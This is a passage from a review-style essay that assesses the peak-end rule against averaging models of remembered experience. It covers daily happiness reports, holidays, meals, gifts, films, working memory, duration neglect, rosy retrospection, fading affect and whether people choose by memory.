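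A defender of the end effect can also grant that endings have no fixed extra weight but argue that they often gain it from the circumstances. Montgomery and Unnava (2009), in *Remember that time?*, found that people remember a holiday that starts badly and improves more fondly than one that does the reverse, if asked right afterwards. Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024), in *First impressions or good endings?*, ran nine studies with 569 people and found that preferences between sequences of rewards depended both on when the rewards came and on when people were asked. Zauberman, Diehl and Ariely (2006), in *Hedonic versus informational evaluations*, found that preferences also depended on whether people were judging how an experience felt or what it told them. This reply keeps the end effect as a regularity, but it means that the equal weights in the peak-end formula describe particular tasks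 and delays and cannot be a general rule of how people judge the past.

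## Where the peak-end rule holds and where the average does better

Researchers have tested the peak-end rule on childbirth, holidays, meals, gifts and ordinary days, as well as on cold water and short films. The peak and the end usually predict how people rate these experiences afterwards, but the average of all the moments often predicts the ratings just as well. If people are judging by the average, the peak and the end may predict the ratings only because they are part of it.

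### One correlation, two explanations

In a 2022 meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes, Alaybek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66) between the peak-end measure and people's overall ratings. The peak and the end can therefore account for about a third of the variation in ratings. The first moment and the least intense moment predicted ratings less well, and duration had almost no effect. The peak-end result held under all the conditions the researchers compared, but the average of the whole experience predicted ratings about as well.

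The peak-end rule and the average are hard to tell apart when they predict similar ratings. The imaginary dental patient's mean pain was 4.25 and her peak-end average was 4.5, so her rating of "about a 5" fits either one.

Cojuharenco and Ryvkin, in *Peak-End rule versus average utility*, identify two conditions under which the peak-end rule and the average rank experiences alike. The first is that people perceive the same thing differently. Someone who finds drilling unusually painful will have a higher peak, end and mean than other patients. The second is that impressions persist, so each moment resembles the one before it, and the peak and end can't be far from the rest of the experience.

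A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the peak and the end get extra weight. To show that, researchers have to put the mean into the same equation and see whether the peak and the end still predict anything.

### Four weeks of happiness reports

Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, ran a test of this kind in everyday life, combining four samples from Germany and Poland with 1,889 people in total. Participants reported how happy they felt on a scale from 1 to 6, four or five times a day for four weeks. They gave 131,575 reports, about 70 per person. Afterwards everyone rated the statement "In general, I feel happy".

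Scharbert and colleagues report figures from which we can calculate how much of a peak-end correlation comes from the mean. The average of a person's best and last moments correlated at about 0.72 with the mean of all their reports, and that mean correlated at 0.68 with their general happiness. If people had judged their general happiness from the mean alone, the peak-end average would have correlated with it at about 0.72 × 0.68 = 0.49. The actual correlation was about 0.59, almost the same as in the meta-analysis. So in these data the mean alone could produce most of the correlation, but not all of it.

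The full equation shows the same pattern. With the other two measures held fixed, a one-standard-deviation rise in the mean went with a rise of 0.52 standard deviations in general happiness, compared with 0.13 for the best moment and 0.14 for the last one. Adding the two moments to the mean raised the share of variation explained from 45.7% to 48.1%. The peak and the end had real effects, but they were far from determining the rating.

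The researchers planned in advance to test two definitions of the peak, the most positive moment and the moment furthest from the person's own norm. They would then focus on whichever predicted more, which gave the peak a good chance. The most positive moment predicted more, but it did not distinguish people well. The average best moment was 5.49 out of 6, so about half of the participants or more must have chosen the top of the scale at least once in four weeks. A finer scale might have shown a larger effect.

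Earlier studies of daily life had disagreed about the rule. Scharbert and colleagues suggest this was partly because most had fewer than 80 participants and some had not controlled for the mean. Two of the studies that did control for it found no reliable effect of either the peak or the end.

### The wording of the question

Scharbert and colleagues also compared different ways of asking about the past. In three of the samples, they randomly assigned each participant one of two further questions. One asked how happy the person had felt over the past four weeks. The other reminded participants of their regular reports and asked what their average response had been.

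The table gives the coefficients for the best and last moment, day and week, from equations that also include the mean. An asterisk marks a coefficient that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Question | Best moment | Last moment | Best day | Last day | Best week | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy in general (1,889 people) | 0.13* | 0.14* | 0.19* | 0.14* | 0.17* | 0.13* |
| Happy over the past four weeks (411) | 0.02 | 0.10* | −0.07 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.20* |
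| Average response (374) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15* | 0.04 | 0.21* | 0.05 |

Single moments had a clear effect only on answers about general happiness. The last moment had a small effect on answers about the past four weeks, but this effect was no longer reliable once the researchers accounted for each person's trend over the period. Neither the best moment nor the last one had a detectable effect on people's estimates of their average response. Results from the two smaller groups are less precise, but imprecision alone would not push the estimates for the best moment so close to zero.

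Two theories made opposite predictions about how a question's wording changes peak and end effects. If the effects come from shortcuts people use when they answer quickly and by intuition, they should be strongest for the familiar general question and weakest for the unusual question about average responses. If the effects come from recalling particular episodes, they should be weakest for the general question, because people answer it from their idea of what they are like. The results for single moments favour the shortcut theory.

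That theory doesn't fit all the results. The mean alone explained 55% of the variation in people's estimates of their average response, 46% in their answers about general happiness and only 34% in their answers about the past four weeks, although the four-week question was supposed to demand more thought than the general one. Scharbert and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for other studies to test, that trying to combine four weeks of memories overwhelms people, who then fall back on how they feel now. A question that directs them to the particular moments when they filled in a report would give them something manageable to combine.

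The larger effects for days and weeks may partly be a statistical artefact. A person's best week contains about a quarter of the reports that make up their mean, and the two correlated at 0.89, so an equation can't cleanly separate their effects. People may also treat a very good week as better evidence of how the month went than a single good moment, which would be sensible.

The same could be true of peaks and ends generally. Scharbert and colleagues point out that people may learn more about how anxious they are from a few stressful situations than from many uneventful days, and that recent feelings show where their life is heading. Someone asked how happy they are in general therefore has a reason to give both extra weight. The extra weight is easier to call an error when people are asked for an average, but it was mostly absent in that case.

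The pattern also doesn't fully hold for other feelings. For anxiety, the peak mattered more than the end. The end had no effect on remembered stress, and people whose energy peaked higher remembered having slightly less energy.

### Days, holidays and meals

The average also does better for ordinary days. In *Evaluating multiepisode events*, Miron-Shatz (2009) used the day reconstruction method with 810 people in the United States, 820 in France and 805 in Denmark. Participants rated the whole day as well as its episodes. The average of their feelings, with each episode weighted by its length, best predicted their rating of the whole day, and how the day ended made no difference.

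Participants also said whether they had had a wonderful or an awful moment during the day. Awful moments lowered their evaluations below what the average predicted, while wonderful ones mattered only occasionally. Both counted more when people compared the day with others than when they rated it on its own. So when people evaluate a day they have lived through, the moments that matter may be the ones they regard as extreme, which aren't necessarily those with the highest or lowest ratings.

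The participants recalled the episodes and judged the day in the same survey, so the average and the evaluation both came from memory. They probably agree more closely than they would if researchers had collected the reports during the day. It is less clear why relying on memory would remove the effect of the end.

Kemp, Burt and Furneaux studied holidays of 2 to 16 days. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in their study, the average of the 24-hour periods best predicted how happy people remembered being, both immediately and a month later. Geng and colleagues, by contrast, found that peaks and ends predicted memories of a holiday for the first few weeks. But Scharbert and colleagues note that Geng's study did not control for the average, so its participants could have judged their holidays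 by the average.

Li and colleagues report that Rode, Rozin and Durlach found clear duration neglect for meals but hardly any effect of the peak or the end. A plain average would produce the same pattern, since it also ignores duration.

Robinson, Blissett and Higgs, in *Peak and end effects on remembered enjoyment of eating*, gave 104 people the same yoghurt, with a pleasant ending for half of them and a bland one for the others. The two groups enjoyed it about equally while eating. Whether the pleasant ending improved their memory of it depended on whether they were "restrained" eaters, people who habitually try to limit what they eat. Averaging over everyone can hide such an effect, which may partly explain why studies of meals find so little.

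### Mixed feelings

Cold water and drilling produce mainly one kind of feeling, but much of life mixes good and bad. The peak-end rule is ambiguous for mixed experiences because the most intense moment could be the best or the worst. Scharbert and colleagues cite earlier research in which peaks and ends affected memories of positive and negative feelings differently, which suggests that a single scale from bad to good may hide part of the pattern.

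In *From Experience to Memory* (2019), Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues tested the rule with a virtual-reality film about 14 minutes long. The viewer is an android that two delighted scientists have just brought to consciousness. One scientist then kills the other and unplugs the viewer. Forty students watched the film and retold it in their own words, and the experimenter divided each account into segments at phrases such as "and then". The students rated their feelings from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive), first overall and then for each segment. About a week later they gave another overall rating.

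Right after the film, the best segment was the strongest predictor of the overall rating and explained 42% of the variation, compared with 29% for the average of the segments. Neither the end nor the peak-end average (the average of the best segment and the end) was a reliable predictor. A week later, the average of the segments was the strongest predictor and explained 46%, compared with 29% for the peak-end average. The students also rated how aroused, as opposed to calm, they had felt. For arousal, the average of the segments was the best predictor both times, though after a week the peak-end average did almost equally well (both 44%).

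On average, the worst segment scored 2.4, the best 7.3 and the last 3.8. The worst was further than the best from the neutral score of 5, so a peak-end rule that defines the peak as the most intense moment would use the worst segment and predict an overall rating of about 3.1. The actual rating was 5.9. The plain average, 4.9, was also too low, but much closer.

With 40 students, the gap between 42% and 29% could easily be due to chance. The method may also have favoured the average, because the students rated the segments after giving their overall rating and could have adjusted every segment a little to match it. Strijbosch and colleagues chose this method to avoid interrupting the film, and they acknowledge that it measures a fresh memory instead of the experience itself.

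### Small gifts

In 2008 Do, Rupert and Wolford reported an example of the peak-end rule: trick-or-treating children who received a chocolate bar and then bubblegum were less satisfied than children who received only the chocolate bar. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No peak-end rule for simple positive experiences observed in children and adults*, estimated that this experiment was so small that it had at best about a 55% chance of detecting even a large effect. They tested the idea again in three experiments with 988 people, using a Mars bar and a lollipop in the first two and toys in the third. Participants rated their satisfaction on a seven-point scale.

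| What people received | Sweets, all ages | Sweets, students | Toys, ages 8 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better gift | 5.72 | 6.02 | 6.04 |
| The lesser gift | 4.53 | 5.08 | 3.70 |
| The better gift, then the lesser one | 5.76 | 5.90 | 5.50 |
| The lesser gift, then the better one | 5.59 | 5.68 | 5.46 |

The third experiment also included children aged 3 to 7, but they liked all the toys about equally, so their ratings can't be used to test the rule.

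The peak-end rule predicts that adding a lollipop after the Mars bar would lower satisfaction to about 5.1, halfway between the ratings for the two sweets. Satisfaction stayed at 5.76. Only the older children with toys showed a noticeable drop, from 6.04 to 5.50, and that could be chance. Mah and Bernstein combined the experiments and found that the data were about eight times as probable if the peak-end rule had no effect as if it had one (a Bayes factor of about 8).

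This result does not support the average, though, which also predicts about 5.1. In both orders, people rated the pair of sweets about as highly as the better sweet alone. The experiment is also a poor test of a rule about memory, because participants rated the sweets straight away and without eating them, so they had very little to remember. Mah and Bernstein think people may be able to judge such short, simple events without a shortcut.

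### What seems to make the difference

The rule does better with labour pain. Chajut and colleagues (2014) compared women's pain during childbirth with their later memory of it. A review by Strijbosch and colleagues lists this among the studies in which the peak, the end and the average of the two all predicted what people remembered. Unlike ordinary days and holidays, labour is extremely painful, the pain dominates other feelings for hours, and the birth clearly marks the end.

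Li and colleagues similarly think that the peak-end rule does better relative to an averaging rule as feelings become more intense and the episode becomes more distinct in time. They add that bad experiences often have a sharp worst moment and a definite end, while pleasant ones tend to trail off.

Intensity cannot be the whole explanation, because the average often does well with pain too. In the colonoscopy trial with the gentler ending, average pain predicted remembered discomfort better than the peak or the final minutes did. Li and colleagues also cite a study of people with rheumatoid arthritis whose recalled pain was related to the average as well as to the peak and the end. Strijbosch and colleagues tried to vary intensity by showing half of their students a longer and more violent version of the attack, but the two groups gave similar ratings, so the comparison couldn't test the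 effect of intensity.

A clear ending seems important, but breaks within an episode have a different effect. Ariely and Zauberman found that such breaks made the pattern of an experience matter less and led people to average its parts. A holiday is full of them, since people sleep every night and do different things by day. This would explain why the average does so well for days and holidays, and it requires no assumption about how intense the feelings were.

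A visit to the doctor does have a definite end, and Li and colleagues surveyed 324 patients at a hospital in Xinjiang a few minutes after their consultations. Ratings of the end of the visit correlated with trust in the doctor at 0.86, compared with 0.84 for ratings of the process and 0.83 for ratings of the moments the researchers had designated as peaks. The differences are tiny, and the patients rated everything on one questionnaire, so anyone with a good overall impression would probably have given high marks throughout. The survey therefore provides little evidence about whether the ending had special weight.

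The evidence that the peak-end rule works better for experiences with a single feeling comes mainly from comparing studies that differ in many other ways. Strijbosch and colleagues suggest that the rule might fail for richer experiences either because two moments can't represent an experience in which many things happen, or because having both good and bad peaks disrupts the relationship between those moments and how people remember the experience. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right, and they recommend an experiment that directly compares simple and mixed experiences.

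In their meta-analysis, Alaybek and colleagues found the peak-end effect in every setting they compared, but this doesn't rule out the conditions above. They measured how well the peak and the end predicted ratings, and if that correlation comes largely from the mean, it would also appear where people judge by the average. Testing whether the extra weight of peaks and ends varies between settings would require many more studies that include the mean as a predictor.

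The influence of wording has better experimental support, because Scharbert and colleagues assigned two of their three questions at random. People remembered the four weeks as more anxious than they had reported at the time, and how much they exaggerated also depended on the question. The standardised difference between remembered and reported anxiety was 1.20 for people who rated their anxiety over the past four weeks and 0.67 for those who estimated their average response.

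## How memory produces these judgments and how they change with time

To rate a two-week holiday afterwards, people have to recall parts of it or rely on an impression they formed while it was going on, and then turn that into a word or a number. Researchers disagree about how much of the rating comes from each source. The disagreement matters for the peak-end rule because a rating based on recalled moments should change once those moments become harder to recall.

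### Which moments come to mind

People who have just heard a list of words usually remember the last few better than those in the middle (the recency effect). They often remember the first few better too (the primacy effect), probably because they keep repeating them to themselves. Distinctive items are also easier to remember. If people judge an experience by the moments that come to mind most easily, the peak-end rule would be a by-product of how memory works, because the peak is distinctive and the ending is recent.

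Montgomery and Unnava (2009) proposed an account of this kind in *Temporal Sequence Effects*. It offers a reason why the peak and the end should matter most, which the idea of a representative moment lacked. Unlike a formula with fixed weights, it also predicts that anything that makes the ending harder to recall should reduce the ending's influence.

In one experiment, participants read about a holiday that either improved or got worse, with incidents ranging from a bad sunburn to discovering a festival. Those who rated the holiday straight away rated the improving version higher. After a delay, participants remembered less of what had happened late in the holiday, and the version that began well was rated higher. Because participants only read about the holiday, the experiment shows how people summarise a story, which may differ from how they summarise a trip of their own.

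In *Retrospective Evaluations of Sequences*, Aldrovandi, Poirier and colleagues looked more closely at the link between recall and ratings. They showed people short lists of neutral words, most with one very unpleasant word at the beginning, middle or end. After each list, participants rated its pleasantness from 0 to 100, then typed the two words that came to mind most readily, followed by any others they remembered. A fourth experiment used short stories told through slides and a recorded voice. The table gives ratings relative to lists or stories with nothing unpleasant in them.

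| Experiment | Participants | Rating when they recalled the unpleasant item | Rating when they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | 38 | −15.7 | −8.5 |
| Word lists, surprise memory test | 113 | −10.3 | +0.3 |
| Word lists, some followed by a distracting task | 79 | −11.7 | −5.9 |
| Stories with slides | 74 | −23.5 | −14.7 |

Ratings were lower when people recalled the unpleasant item, and lowest when it was among the first things they recalled. This fits earlier research suggesting that people stop searching their memory once they feel reasonably sure of an answer, so what they recall first affects their answer most.

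The link could have another cause, since someone who reacts strongly to a word may both remember it better and dislike the list more. The third experiment tested this by interfering with memory after the list had ended. In half of the trials, participants spent ten seconds typing every second letter of the alphabet from a given starting point before rating the list. The typing removed the memory advantage of the last word. It also improved the ratings of lists that ended with an unpleasant word by about half a standard deviation, but made no reliable difference to the ratings of other lists. This suggests that people had not settled on a rating while the words were appearing.

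Another possible explanation is that people partly rate how they feel at the moment of answering. An unpleasant last word leaves a bad feeling, and ten seconds of typing gives it time to pass. In an experiment reported in *Affective integration in climate change communication* (Karlsson-Larsson, Asutay and Västfjäll, 2026), 464 people saw sets of three pictures, showing a wildfire, a healthy forest and an environmentally friendly action, in varying orders. The last picture had the most influence on how they said they felt right then. The ending can therefore affect a rating simply because people still feel its effects.

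Recall is probably not the whole explanation either. In three of the four experiments with words and stories, people rated the material as less pleasant than neutral material even when they did not recall the unpleasant item. Some may have remembered it without typing it, but otherwise it must have influenced an impression they had already formed. Aldrovandi and colleagues say their results fit two accounts. People may judge from memory alone, or they may form an impression as they go and then adjust it according to what they recall.

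Negative events are also easier to remember than positive ones. Ganzach and Yaor therefore predict in *The Retrospective Evaluation of Positive and Negative Affect* that the peak will matter more when people look back on bad feelings, and the end more when they look back on good ones. This agrees with what Fredrickson and Kahneman found using film clips and what Scharbert and colleagues found for anxiety.

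Early moments sometimes count for more than recent ones. Sinclair and colleagues had people open boxes of objects, each with a value, in a task modelled on a garage sale. All the boxes were worth the same in total, but the valuable objects were either spread evenly or clustered at the beginning, middle or end. Shortly afterwards, people strongly preferred the boxes that began with the valuable objects and overestimated their worth. Yet they were worse at remembering what the individual objects in those boxes had been worth, as if they had attached the value to the box instead. After a night's delay, the position of the cluster did not affect how much people liked a box.

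A delay therefore weakened the influence of the ending in the holiday experiment and of the beginning in the garage sale. This difference is hard to explain because the materials were so different, but neither result fits a rule whose weights stay constant over time. Sinclair and colleagues also found that people who judged the boxes soon after opening them continued to prefer early rewards. An early judgment can apparently persist on its own, so researchers who ask for a rating right after an experience may influence what people say about it later.

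### A running judgment

People can also summarise an experience without recalling any of its moments. They could keep a single judgment in mind and adjust it a little as each new moment arrives. In the simplest version,

new judgment = (1 − *a*) × old judgment + *a* × current moment,

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each moment moves the judgment.

Suppose that *a* is 0.4 for the imaginary dental patient, who reported pain of 2, 6, 6 and 3. Her judgment starts at 2, rises to 3.6 and then 4.6, and finishes at 3.9. The four minutes have weights of about 22%, 14%, 24% and 40%, so the last minute counts most although she has not singled it out. Duration also has little effect. If her pain had stayed at 6 for forty minutes instead of two, her judgment would have settled at 6 and then fallen to 4.8 in the final minute, less than one point above her original rating.

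This version gives no extra weight to the peak, but it could if intense moments moved the judgment further. If *a* is 0.6 for the two minutes at 6 and stays at 0.4 for the other two, the patient's final judgment is 4.4, close to her peak-end average of 4.5. A running judgment can therefore produce ratings similar to those the peak-end rule predicts, even if the patient forgets every minute of the drilling.

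Schäfer, Zimmermann and Sedlmeier (2014), in *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*, expected listeners to update their judgments in this way. They contrast two theories of memory, one in which people store an experience like a film and can integrate all of it, and one in which they keep only a few snapshots. In their experiment, 54 psychology students continuously reported how intense their emotions were while listening to 11 unfamiliar songs, and rated each song overall after hearing it. The average of the reports influenced the ratings most, but the peaks and the end also contributed substantially. This result falls between the two theories and fits a running judgment in which some moments count more than others.

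An earlier music study by Rozin and colleagues could not show which explanation was right. According to Schäfer and colleagues, its overall ratings correlated almost equally with the peak (0.82), the peak-end average (0.81) and the plain average (0.80). The peak-end average was the best predictor for only 3 of the 20 listeners.

### The limits of working memory

Averaging a long experience is hard for anyone who has to hold every moment in mind. Working memory, which keeps information available for a few seconds while a person uses it, holds only a few items. In *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory*, Lim, Yoon and colleagues (2020) investigated how people judge a series of events despite this limit. Sixty-six heterosexual men rated the attractiveness of several hundred pictures of women twice, a week apart. In a later session,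 they saw the pictures in sequences of four or seven and rated their overall satisfaction with each sequence.

For sequences of four, the plain average of the picture ratings correlated at 0.72 with the overall rating, compared with 0.51 for the best picture and 0.43 for the last. Lim and colleagues then calculated which weights would predict the overall ratings best:

| How they ordered the four pictures | First weight | Second | Third | Fourth |
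|---|---|---|---|---|
| From first shown to last shown | 23% | 22% | 27% | 28% |
| From least liked to most liked | 18% | 17% | 28% | 38% |

Under a plain average, every weight would be 25%. With the weights in the second row, a sequence of pictures rated 2, 4, 6 and 8 gets an overall rating of 5.7, compared with a plain average of 5. The best picture counted for more than its share, and the last picture for slightly more than its share. However, neither set of weights predicted ratings reliably better than the plain average.

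Lim and colleagues also showed the men sequences of 100 pictures and asked them every 8 to 13 pictures to rate everything they had seen so far. The plain average still predicted these ratings better than the peak, the end or the peak-end average. But in the longer sequences the end predicted relatively better, and the peak relatively worse, than in sequences of four. A model that used only a window of recent pictures, weighted by how much the man liked them, did better than the same model applied to the whole sequence.

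With a fixed window, even a striking picture stops counting as soon as it drops out, so the researchers also built a model in which the influence of earlier pictures fades gradually, at a rate that depends on how much the man liked them. The best model combined the window with the fading. How quickly a man discounted earlier pictures was also related to his score on a working memory test, in which he had to say where a particular picture had appeared in a sequence of four.

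That correlation is the study's most interesting result because it links the pattern of a person's ratings to a separate measure of what they can hold in mind. The combined model's success is less impressive, since a model with more adjustable parts usually fits better. The researchers also took each picture's rating from a different day and assumed the picture felt the same within a sequence, although an attractive face may seem less attractive after a more attractive one.

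Lim and colleagues think that participants judged each sequence when it ended rather than keeping a running judgment. They note that ratings were harder to predict when good and bad pictures alternated, an order that should not matter to someone who updates after each picture. This is weak evidence, because correlations also fall when sequences have similar averages, and alternating the pictures may have evened out the averages. The ten-second typing task is stronger evidence that something happens after an experience ends, but it shows only that people adjust their impressions, which they may already have formed during the experience. For now, the evidence seems to fit best with people forming an impression as they go and then correcting it with whatever they can recall.

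### Misremembering how long things lasted

Duration neglect may come from errors in memory for time as well as from inattention. Mengsi Li and Regina Lapate tested this by arranging 396 emotional film clips, each a few seconds long, into 72 sequences that mixed pleasant and unpleasant clips. Sixty students rated their feelings during each sequence and again afterwards. They then put still images from the clips back in order and estimated how much of the sequence had been unpleasant.

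Li and Lapate compared each overall rating with what an ideal observer would give, the average of the momentary ratings weighted by how long each clip lasted. They counted any difference as bias. Students who made larger errors about how long the unpleasant clips had lasted showed more bias, neglected duration more, and had a stronger general tendency towards negative moods. These associations were moderate, between 0.29 and 0.37. The published version, *The Emotion Filmmaker*, concludes that biases in remembered emotion may stem partly from errors in memory for time. As in the picture study, the end had more influence on the rating in longer sequences.

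The students as a group did not neglect duration, although the peak and the end had extra influence, so the finding is about why some people neglect it more than others. The finding is also a correlation, and the influence could run the other way. Because the students rated each sequence before estimating the times, someone who had just called a sequence horrible might have concluded that the horrible parts took up most of it. To test this, researchers would have to change people's memory for time without changing how they feel, for example by showing some of them a clock.

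This would not rule out inattention, which seems to have played a part in the cold-water experiment. People may neglect duration because they misremember it or because they know it but do not use it. A written record of how long a procedure lasted would help in the first case, but in the second, someone would have to draw the patient's attention to the duration.

### After a few weeks

Most experiments behind the peak-end rule collected ratings within minutes or hours. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Hedonic Evaluation over Short and Long Retention Intervals*, compared short and long delays in two experiments. People based their evaluations on the peak and the end only after a short delay, and the researchers estimate that this pattern changes between three and seven weeks after the experience.

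They explain it by distinguishing two kinds of memory. Episodic memory is memory of particular events at a particular time and place, such as the afternoon when the rain started. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as the belief that one enjoys walking holidays. People relied on episodic memory after a short delay and on both kinds after a long one. As the details fade, a person can still answer "How was the holiday?" from their beliefs about the place, holidays or themselves.

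Michael Robinson and Gerald Clore had proposed a similar account of reports about emotions. Robinson and Barrett (2009), in *Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion*, describe the evidence, which came from measuring how long people took to answer. When people reported how they had felt over periods shorter than the last few weeks, longer periods took them more time, as one would expect if they were recalling particular occasions and combining them. Beyond a few weeks, they answered slightly faster as the period grew longer. They reported on the last few years about as quickly as on the last few months, which would hardly be possible if they were looking through years of episodes.

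Beliefs also affect how people report their feelings. Men and women tend to differ more in how emotional they say they are when they describe their feelings in general or in retrospect than when they describe the present moment. A likely reason is that women believe they are more emotional than men, and people draw on such beliefs when they have no current feeling to report.

Robinson and Barrett tested the idea with self-esteem in three studies of 69, 37 and 44 people. In the first, students saw 60 words for emotions, twice each, and rated how strongly they experienced each emotion in general. When people rated their emotions over long periods, those with higher self-esteem reported stronger positive and weaker negative emotions, and this link was stronger in quick answers than in slow ones. The pattern did not appear when people in the third study rated how they felt right then. Even if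 people with high self-esteem really do feel better, that would not explain why the link depends on how quickly they answer. Robinson and Barrett say other theories could also explain the results.

Both lines of research place the change at roughly the same time, a few weeks after the event, which makes each more believable. But there are two objections to the claim that peak and end effects disappear. First, Geng and colleagues did not control for the plain average, which may have produced the early effects. Second, in Scharbert and colleagues' data, single moments counted most in answers about happiness in general, even though those answers should depend most on beliefs. A delay and a general question may therefore affect judgments differently, although both make people rely less on particular memories.

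### Which way memories drift

The peak-end rule is a claim about which moments of an experience influence its rating. Researchers use different comparisons to find the direction in which recalled feelings differ from the original ones.

| Finding | What researchers compare | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Peak-end rule | An overall rating with particular moments of the same episode | The rating is close to the average of the most intense moment and the last one |
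| Memory-experience gap | A rating of a whole period with the average of ratings made during it | The rating of the whole period is more intense, for good and bad feelings alike |
| Rosy retrospection | How good people remember an event as being with how good they said it was at the time | They remember it as better |
| Fading affect bias | How strongly a memory makes people feel now with how strongly the event did | Both good and bad feelings fade, but bad ones fade more |

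### The gap between felt and recalled emotion

Scharbert and colleagues' participants recalled their feelings as more extreme than they had reported them, a pattern called the memory-experience gap. *The “Memory-Experience Gap” for Affect Does Not Reflect a General Memory Bias* (2024) casts doubt on many researchers' interpretation that the gap shows memory exaggerates feelings. In the study, people rated their feelings every day, and at the end of the week they rated both the week as a whole and each of its days from memory.

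People gave higher ratings for the whole week than the average of their daily ratings, for both positive and negative feelings, so the usual gap appeared. But when they rated each day from memory, they gave lower ratings than they had during the week. If memory inflated feelings, these ratings should have been higher. The gap seems to depend on the length of the period that people are rating.

This could happen even if people remember every day correctly. Suppose someone rates their anger at 0 on six days of a week and at 6 on the day of a quarrel, for an average of 0.9. Asked how angry they were that week, they might reasonably answer 2 or 3 because the week included a serious quarrel. As with "total pain", the person and the researcher may understand the question differently. The 2024 study covers days and a week, and according to the paper, other designs and groups of people need testing.

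### Rosy retrospection

Terence Mitchell, Leigh Thompson and colleagues named rosy retrospection in the 1990s. For a 1997 paper, they surveyed people before, during and after a trip to Europe, a Thanksgiving holiday and a three-week bicycle tour in California. People looked forward to the event more than they enjoyed it at the time, and afterwards they remembered it as better than they had found it.

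The researchers propose that small annoyances and disappointments take up a lot of attention during a trip but are soon forgotten. A cyclist climbing a wet hill thinks about the rain, but a month later thinks about having crossed California. This explanation applies to pleasant events that people chose and expected to enjoy, not to experiences in general.

People can also come to remember bad events as having felt worse than they did. In *Overestimating the intensity of negative feelings in autobiographical memory*, Castillo, Fan and colleagues (2024) report that people overestimated how intense their negative feelings about the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the COVID-19 pandemic had been.

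Robinson and Clore's account can accommodate both directions. If people fill gaps in their memory with general beliefs, they should remember a holiday as more fun than it was, because holidays are supposed to be fun, and a terrorist attack as more frightening, because everyone knows it was frightening. On this explanation, memories shift towards what the person expects such an event to be like, with no built-in preference for the pleasant. Nobody seems to have tested this by following the same people through events of both kinds, and it does not explain why people remember the days of a week as milder than they were.

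### The fading affect bias

The fading affect bias is about the feeling a memory brings now. Someone may remember that a divorce was dreadful but feel only mild regret when thinking about it. This is fading affect but not rosy retrospection, because the person still rates the divorce as badly as before.

Researchers usually study the bias with diaries. People record events and rate how pleasant or unpleasant each one is. Months or years later, they reread the descriptions and rate how the events make them feel now. In a 2003 review, Richard Walker, John Skowronski and Charles Thompson argued that feelings about unpleasant events fade more than feelings about pleasant ones. Timothy Ritchie and colleagues reported in 2015 that the bias appears in a range of cultures.

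One explanation is that people work to reduce the effects of bad events, for example by reinterpreting them or finding something useful in them, and have no reason to do the same with good ones. Talking about an event also seems to help. The bias is an average, and individual memories can go the other way. A couple's first holiday, for example, may become painful to think about after they separate. The bias is also weaker in people with depressive symptoms, which fits the idea that it reflects successful coping.

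People in these studies choose which events to write down, and may leave out the ones they find hardest to think about. The studies also cover events that people can describe in a sentence or two, so they provide little evidence of how feelings about a long illness or an unhappy job change over time.

The peak-end rule's prediction for an episode would not change as the feeling faded. If a traveller's best moment was an 8 and the last day a 4, the rule averages these to 6, whether the traveller is asked after a day or a year. If the traveller's rating rises from 6 to 7 over that year, the cause could be rosy retrospection, or the dull last day could have become harder to recall, so that the best moment now counts for more. Distinguishing these explanations requires reports made during the trip, several later ratings, and a test of what the traveller still remembers at the time of each rating.

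## Do people choose by what they remember?

A traveller whose rating of a trip rises from 6 to 7 over a year may well book the same trip again, because the memory is better than the trip was. Kahneman and colleagues think that people usually decide in this way whether to repeat an experience. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People can learn from their own experience only through what they retain of it.
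2. What they retain is a summary that departs from total utility in regular ways, for instance by leaving out duration.
3. So when people choose whether to repeat an experience, they follow the summary, even where it conflicts with what they felt at the time.

The students who chose the longer cold-water trial fit the argument well. But the conclusion that people choose by what they remember also depends on an unstated assumption, that they consult their own past when they choose, and they often have other information to use.

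### Would you take the same holiday again?

In *What to Do on Spring Break?* (2003), Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues tested the conclusion outside the laboratory by following 41 college students through their spring holiday. Two weeks before leaving, the students predicted how much they would enjoy the break and how strongly they would feel five pleasant and five unpleasant emotions. During the trip, which lasted eight days on average, a handheld computer prompted them seven times a day to answer the same questions about how they felt at that moment. They rated the trip from memory a few days after it ended and again after four weeks. A week after that, they said on a scale from 1 to 7 whether they would take the same trip over again, knowing what they now knew.

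The students expected and remembered more enjoyment than they reported during the trip, by at least 0.6 standard deviations, and more unpleasant feelings, by at least 0.5. Students who had felt better during the trip had a stronger wish to repeat it, but this wish was more closely related to remembered enjoyment than to momentary enjoyment. When the researchers put expected, momentary and remembered enjoyment into one model, only remembered enjoyment predicted the wish to repeat the trip.

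The result is impressive because the memory measure was a single questionnaire, which is much less reliable than an average of dozens of reports, and the less reliable measure usually does worse in a comparison like this. But with only 41 people, the researchers could easily have missed a modest direct effect of momentary enjoyment. The students also rated their memories and stated their wishes only a week apart, so the two answers may agree partly because people like to be consistent.

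Beliefs about holidays could produce the same pattern. The students' expectations influenced their memories even after accounting for what they had reported during the trip. Schwarz and Xu (2011), in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?*, argue that expectation, choice and memory tend to agree, which obscures what people could learn from the experience itself. Someone convinced that a beach holiday is fun will predict fun, remember fun and want to go back, even after a week of rain. In that case the memory matches the choice but doesn't cause it.

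A person can also retain two things from an experience, an overall verdict and a set of remembered moments. To separate the two, Stragà, Del Missier and colleagues (2017), in *Memory underpinnings of future intentions*, showed 120 students 28 minutes of a Lebanese comedy. A week later, the students rated the film as a whole, listed the scenes they remembered and rated how pleasant each had been. They also said how much they wanted to see the rest of the film or a sequel, what they would pay, and whether they would recommend it. The overall rating explained 72% of the variation in these answers. The remembered scenes explained almost nothing more, although students recalled about eight each and nearly always described them accurately.

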